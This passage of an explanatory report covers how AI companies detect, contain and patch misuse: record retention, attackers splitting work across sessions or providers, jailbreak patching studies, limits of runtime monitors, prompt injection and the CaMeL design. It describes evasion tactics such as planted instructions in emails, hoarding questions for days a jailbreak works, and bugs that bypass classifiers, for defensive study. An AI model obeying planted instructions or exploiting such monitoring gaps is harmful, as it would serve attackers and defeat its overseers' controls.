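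A stolen access key gives the thief free computing and makes the thief's activity look like the owner's. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some of the attackers in Talos's study appeared to be using compromised company accounts. An identity check won't catch this kind of misuse, because the real customer has already passed it. The AI provider needs a record of each customer's normal activity so that it can notice when, for example, a customer who usually summarises invoices starts scanning foreign networks.

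### Data retention and its cost to customers

Because of this need for records, Anthropic began requiring with Fable 5 that requests and answers be stored for 30 days. Many businesses had previously used its models under "zero data retention", which meant Anthropic did not keep their data after answering. Staff can also study a newly reported jailbreak by searching the stored records for earlier uses of it.

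Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* called the change a "huge adjustment" for businesses, and Anthropic said it carried "real costs for us with customers". A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own clients, rewrite contracts and arrange audits. Strict rules govern who may read some customers' data, such as legal advice, unpublished financial information and drug safety reports.

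To meet these objections, Anthropic worked with over 100 customers on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system in which customers keep the records and review the warnings themselves. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the system is ready. In the meantime, the company cannot search those customers' past conversations for patterns, although its classifiers still check each request.

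The design suits cases in which the customer is a victim. A bank's security team will know better than Anthropic whether an employee was supposed to be testing a server at 3 a.m. The design works less well if the people who receive the warnings are involved in the misuse, so it matters which customers are eligible.

Thirty days is also short compared with some of the projects that companies want to detect. Someone who spread 100 requests evenly over a year would have only about eight on record at any time, unless an early warning had led staff to keep more. Longer storage would help catch such people, but it would leave more private material for a thief to steal or a government to demand.

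False alarms are a privacy problem as well as a waste of reviewers' time. If one flag in a thousand is correct, people who review every flag will read 999 innocent conversations for each malicious one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think companies should tell users that requests to powerful models are not private, much like emails to a contractor. That is easier to accept for a specialised biology service than for a general chatbot to which people describe their illnesses and marriages. Automated searches that show reviewers only the suspicious passages would reduce the intrusion, but reviewers often need the surrounding conversation to judge a flag.

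### Misuse that no single company can see

Attackers can make misuse harder to recognise by dividing it into parts that each look harmless. The rocket developers in Yemen hid the purpose of their software and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft purchase documents for goods with military uses. Anthropic found this especially hard to detect because requests for price quotes and supplier lists are ordinary.

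A company with stored records can sometimes put the parts back together, but only if it has enough of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. In the earlier example, the rule of three flags caught 88 per cent of attackers who sent all 100 requests to one company. If an attacker sent 25 requests to each of four companies using the same rule and monitor, each company would have about a 13 per cent chance of catching the attacker. There would be about a 42 per cent chance that at least one company did, and any that missed the attacker would still not know about it.

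Sharing information would recover some of the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic warn other companies and the authorities, usually after they have identified an operation. To catch an attacker whose activity looks suspicious only when combined across companies, they would have to share weaker signals about people who have not clearly done anything wrong. Most of those people would be innocent, for the same reason that most flags are false.

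None of this monitoring covers an open-weight model that someone runs at home. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the release of weights the strongest objection to the light regulation it favours. Greenblatt and Shlegeris say their proposal does not help with such models. They hope companies will not release the weights of models that make bioweapons substantially easier to build, at least until the world has strong enough defences.

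Some attackers already combine hosted models with models they run themselves. Anthropic found a Chinese military researcher using Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and connecting that software to another model he ran on a private network. OpenAI reports that a Chinese programme of covert online operations favours Chinese open-weight models that its operators run themselves. Banning such users from the hosted model still leaves them with a working alternative, which will matter more as open-weight models improve.

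Goertzel is less worried about this in cybersecurity. Most people will use whichever service is cheapest and most convenient, so if the main services keep good checks, defenders will do far more work with AI than attackers who have to run their own copies. Goertzel does not extend the argument to biological weapons, because defenders cannot patch a pathogen after its release. Even for software, the argument holds only if defenders use their advantage and running a private copy stays expensive enough to deter attackers.

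Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company, which could keep records and close accounts much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. When a criminal runs a model on their own computer, the first visible trace may be the phishing email or attempted break-in. Email providers, banks and the intended victims are best placed to notice it.

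## Containing and stopping a breach

Detecting a breach prevents harm only if someone can still stop some of the harm. An AI company that catches an attacker halfway into a hospital's network can cut off the attacker's access to its tools. If it finds a completed poison recipe in its records, it can ban the user, but the user will still have the recipe.

### From one answer to a whole model

A company that hosts its model can interrupt misuse at five levels. Larger interruptions stop more misuse, but they affect more people who have done nothing wrong.

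| Level | Who else it affects | Known response time |
|---|---|---|
| An answer in progress | Nobody | Moments, because a classifier checks the text as the model produces it |
| An agent's task | Anyone waiting for the result | Immediate if a monitor checks each action first, otherwise as long as a review takes |
| An account | Anyone who shares it | Ten days to trace the full extent of the 2025 espionage campaign, with bans along the way |
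| A jailbreak technique | People whose harmless requests resemble it | Often 1 to 10 days, but weeks to months for deep flaws |
| A whole model | Every customer | Under five hours for Fable 5 |

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the company's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gives the times for blocking a technique. Anthropic could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, but deploying it sometimes took days.

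The fix for Amazon's technique took longer, reaching the public 20 days after Amazon called officials. Talks with the government and the government's own tests took up some of that time, so the technical work may have been much quicker. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic now says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

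Withdrawing a whole model can be faster than fixing it because nobody has to work out who is misusing it or how. A company could also withdraw only part of the service, such as by blocking every virology question for a day while it retrains a classifier.

Safeguards can also fail without an attack. Cunningham and colleagues found in testing that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, since even a perfect classifier can't block requests that bypass it. If Anthropic's output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, the company would treat that period as somewhat worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was available. A safer design returns an error when the classifier isn't working.

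### Patching a jailbreak from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a company could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. The study used six known kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each protected by a classifier that read the user's requests.

For each kind of jailbreak, the researchers gave the defence one or more successful examples. Another language model then wrote about 1,000 variations aimed at different harmful requests, a step the researchers call jailbreak proliferation. They used these variations, along with harmless requests, to update the defence.

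Of the five updating methods compared, retraining the classifier worked best. After one example of each kind of attack, it reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6 per cent, and that of altered versions the classifier had not trained on by 93.6 per cent. Most of the benefit depended on the variations. Without them, the average success rate across both sorts of attack was 12 per cent, compared with about 1.3 per cent with the full set.

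Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the researchers say this is probably partly because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection.

The experiment also assumed that the company could recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it. If an attacker keeps a jailbreak private and the company's monitors miss it, the company has no example to train on. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how such a response system works might design jailbreaks to exploit it.

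Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attempted to break its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, trained on variations of the earlier ones and tested on the later ones. The attack success rate fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. This test is more realistic because the later prompts came from people still looking for new ways past the classifiers. The patch also raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent, although Anthropic thought training on more harmless biology would probably reduce them.

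A company that keeps patching must make sure that each update does not undo earlier ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) trained a classifier on a series of new attacks, then tested it on familiar prompts. The classifier's median F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was then 85 per cent, and it showed little sign of forgetting. Patching the main model carries a greater risk to its useful answers. *PatchBench* (2026) collects cases in which particular models gave usable harmful help, so that researchers can repair each failure and check whether the repair damaged the model's behaviour on similar prompts.

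*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares patching to an arms race that defenders cannot win while a new attack takes far less work than a new defence. One simple way to bypass developers' instructions to OpenAI's models worked for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. Getting past the safeguards on the best-protected subjects has since become much harder, so defenders are at less of a disadvantage than they were. But being able to retrain a classifier in under an hour would not have helped much with a weakness that required a new kind of defence.

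### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Patching a classifier helps against future attacks, but to stop one already under way, a company needs a monitor that can halt the model or agent. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows which rules such a monitor can enforce.

Some monitors, such as firewalls, observe each step a program takes and halt the program if it is about to break a rule. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing the program does afterward can correct it.

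"Send no messages after reading a file" is a rule of this kind. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It allows every step until the program does so, and after that it allows everything except sending a message, which it prevents by halting the program.

A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce the rule "Every customer who pays must eventually get the service." If a customer has paid and is still waiting, the program might provide the service a minute later, so it has never definitely broken the rule. Halting it would guarantee that the customer got nothing. With a ten-second deadline, there would be a definite point at which the program had broken the rule, but the monitor still could not enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing.

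Rules about keeping secrets cause a different problem. Suppose an agent reads a confidential memo about a merger and then announces that the office will close on Friday. The announcement reveals something about the memo if the agent would have written something else had the memo been different, but the monitor sees only what the agent wrote. A company could forbid all announcements after the agent reads a confidential memo, but that would block harmless ones too.

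In a related result about programs that may run indefinitely, Pérez-Acle proves that watching a program will eventually reveal any forbidden action it takes, but that no procedure can reliably confirm every leak of a secret or every failure to respond.

The monitor must also observe every relevant step. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and a rule against sending messages fails if the monitor's designers overlook one. The designers must also prevent the program from altering the monitor.

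A monitor on an AI agent can easily enforce a rule like "connect only to the servers on this list", but it needs other evidence of what the user intends to enforce one like "do not help anyone plan an attack".

### Reversible and irreversible harm

If a single answer contains complete instructions for a weapon, nobody can take the information back once the user has read it. Banning the account may still prevent further help, and a report to the police may prevent the attack.

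A long intrusion gives defenders more time to detect it. Suppose an attacker needs 40 sessions with a model to break into a company and copy its customer records. If each session has an independent 5 per cent chance of detection, the chance that the attacker finishes unnoticed is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. For an attacker who needs only one session, that chance is 95 per cent.

The advantage shrinks if the company is slow to act. If the attacker gets through ten more sessions between a detection and the resulting ban, the company must detect the attack within the first 29 sessions to stop it, and the attacker's chance of finishing rises to about 23 per cent. A ban can also come after the harm is done. If the attacker copies the records in the tenth session, the chance of doing so unnoticed is about 60 per cent, and a ban in the twentieth session will not recover the records.

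Cutting off an attacker's access to the model may leave the attacker inside the victim's network. A stolen password still works after the AI company has closed the account used to help steal it. The victim has to change its passwords and remove any software the attacker installed, so the AI company needs to warn the victim as well as ban the attacker.

Peng and colleagues likewise expect rapid patching to work best when each failure does little harm and an attacker needs a jailbroken model for a long time. They consider patching alone inadequate if one answer could cause great damage.

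Anthropic assumed in 2025 that someone with only basic scientific training would need dozens of answers, spread over weeks or months, to make a weapon of mass destruction. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that would still allow up to 6 to 12 days of access. An attacker could save up questions and ask them all on one of those days. The wait between those days would matter more if the attacker needed further advice after each failed experiment.

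The estimate leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves. Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would find one long before bounty hunters and other testers did. It also acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that require only a little guidance.

A cyberattack can have a similar turning point. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating because of a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The attacker will still know about the flaw after the company blocks the jailbreak. But unlike a weapon recipe, this information becomes less useful once users install a fix.

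### Limiting what an agent may do

Companies can also limit the damage in advance by restricting an agent's permissions. They can put the agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer or network. They can give it access only to what its current task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. They can also require a person to approve any step that is hard to reverse, such as paying an invoice or deleting records.

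Suppose a dental practice uses an agent to arrange appointments. The agent needs the calendar and a way to send reminders, but not the patients' X-rays or the practice's bank account. It might move an appointment on its own but ask the receptionist before cancelling a whole day's bookings. If somebody manipulated the agent, they might muddle the calendar, but the practice's money and medical records would be safe.

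Approval works best when requests are rare. A receptionist who has to approve 200 reminders a day will probably stop reading them and may miss an important one.

Much of the interest in permissions comes from prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that an agent reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, argued that developers may never be able to prevent it completely. The centre publishes some of its staff's work without their surnames.

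The title refers to an older kind of attack, in which someone enters text on a website and gets the site's database to run it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the commands. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Training a model to prioritise its developer's instructions makes an attack less likely to succeed, but the model still processes instructions and data in the same way.

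David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that outsiders may always be able to trick into using its authority for them. Developers should limit what the model can do by using ordinary software that does not rely on a language model's judgment. For example, when the model reads something from an outsider, the software should reduce its permissions to those the outsider would have. Developers should also log the model's actions and investigate failed attempts to use its tools, since an attacker will often need several tries. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

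The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains why a defence that works 99 per cent of the time may not be good enough. Parameterised queries give complete protection against SQL injection when developers use them correctly, and Willison thinks no online database would be safe if they worked only 99 per cent of the time. If an attacker sent 10,000 malicious emails to AI assistants with a defence that was 99 per cent effective, about 100 could be expected to succeed. Strict permissions would limit what the attacker could do each time.

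### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is one of the best-known attempts to enforce this separation outside the model. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed it in 2025, building on Willison's earlier idea of using one language model to plan a task and another to read untrusted material. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from.

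Suppose an office manager asks an agent to send the lunch menu to the address in Priya's latest email. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the manager's request and writes a short program that will find the email, extract an address and send the menu there. It never sees the email itself.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the address. It has no access to any tools.
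3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, labels the address with its source and a list of who may read it.
4. Before sending the menu, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's security policy.

If the email contains a planted instruction to forward the company's accounts, the instruction may affect the second model's output, but the model cannot add a step to the program. It could still return the wrong address, but the label marks the address as coming from an untrusted email, so the policy can block the message or require the manager's approval.

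*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this kind of design mathematically and proves that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value the system still labels as trusted. In its example, a planted instruction cannot change an email's subject or body, though it might change the recipient. The guarantee covers how information flows through every possible run, so a monitor that only watches one run and halts it cannot provide it.

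CaMeL did well on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants hostile instructions in the material they read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all attacks while completing tasks about as well as agents normally do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports a modest loss of usefulness but much better security than simpler defences such as limiting the available tools or marking untrusted text. The paper predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs.

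CaMeL is also significantly slower than simpler defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a form of Python, a programming language whose flexibility makes it hard to give strong guarantees about where information goes. The paper recommends a more restrictive language designed for security. CaMeL is also less suited to tasks whose steps can't be planned in advance, such as when a manager asks an agent to read the day's emails and do whatever they require.

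CaMeL can still add protection where a sandbox falls short. An agent allowed to send email could leak a confidential document in a message that looks normal, and a sandbox that permits email would not stop it. CaMeL can check whether the recipient is allowed to see the document.

### When the user is the attacker

These designs protect users from third parties but do much less against misuse. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and bases its plan on it. If a criminal asks for help breaking into a network, CaMeL will base its plan on that request and protect the plan from interference by anyone else.

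Human approval has the same weakness, because the person approving each step may be the attacker. An attacker who runs an agent on their own computer can also choose its tools and permissions. The model's developer can refuse the requests or close the account but does not control the attacker's computer.

Permissions are more useful when the organisation that sets them is not the one misusing the agent. A bank can require a second employee to approve its agent's transfers, so a thief who steals one clerk's password still needs that approval to move money through the agent. An AI company can also limit agents that run on its own servers, for example by preventing them from scanning outside networks.

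The design's division of labour may also help with monitoring. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a monitor in which one role reads the suspicious material and another decides whether to raise an alarm. This could make it harder for an attacker to influence the verdict by planting instructions in the conversation under review, but it would not help the monitor recognise a disguised request.

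### The costs of interruption

Even a low rate of false positives can interrupt many long tasks. The final version of Anthropic's second-generation classifiers flagged 0.05 per cent of real exchanges for refusal. If an agent's task takes 200 exchanges and each independently has that chance of a false alarm, about 9.5 per cent of harmless tasks will be interrupted at least once. In practice, most tasks would probably run without trouble, while those involving biology or security would be interrupted much more often.

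Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can do more harm than letting it finish or never starting it. An agent stopped while moving patient records between two hospital systems might leave some records in neither. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent save its progress, make changes that staff can undo, and pause at points where the system still works. For some jobs, such as adjusting a building's heating during a cold spell, a person or a simpler program has to take over as soon as the agent stops.

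Withdrawing a whole model causes much more disruption. Anthropic said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people when it had to disable the model. Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, but a replacement may give different answers or fail at tasks the original could do. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent referrals, or a security team that relies on one to examine an attack, should test a replacement beforehand and make sure staff can still do the work without either model.

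A policy of withdrawing models after any jailbreak would also let attackers deprive defenders of a model by publishing a minor jailbreak and waiting for the company or the government to shut the model down. Matching the response to the severity of the breach would make this harder. Blocking one technique or suspending answers on one subject will often be enough, though a company may have to withdraw the whole model if attackers are causing serious harm and it cannot find a narrower way to stop them.

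A developer can't use any of the five levels of interruption to control an open-weight model on someone else's computer. Open-weight models trail the leading hosted ones by only a few months, so withdrawing a hosted model may keep a dangerous ability from attackers only briefly.

For open weights, the main decision therefore comes before release. A developer unsure how people will misuse a model can host it for several months, watch what happens, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer limit people to the hosted version.
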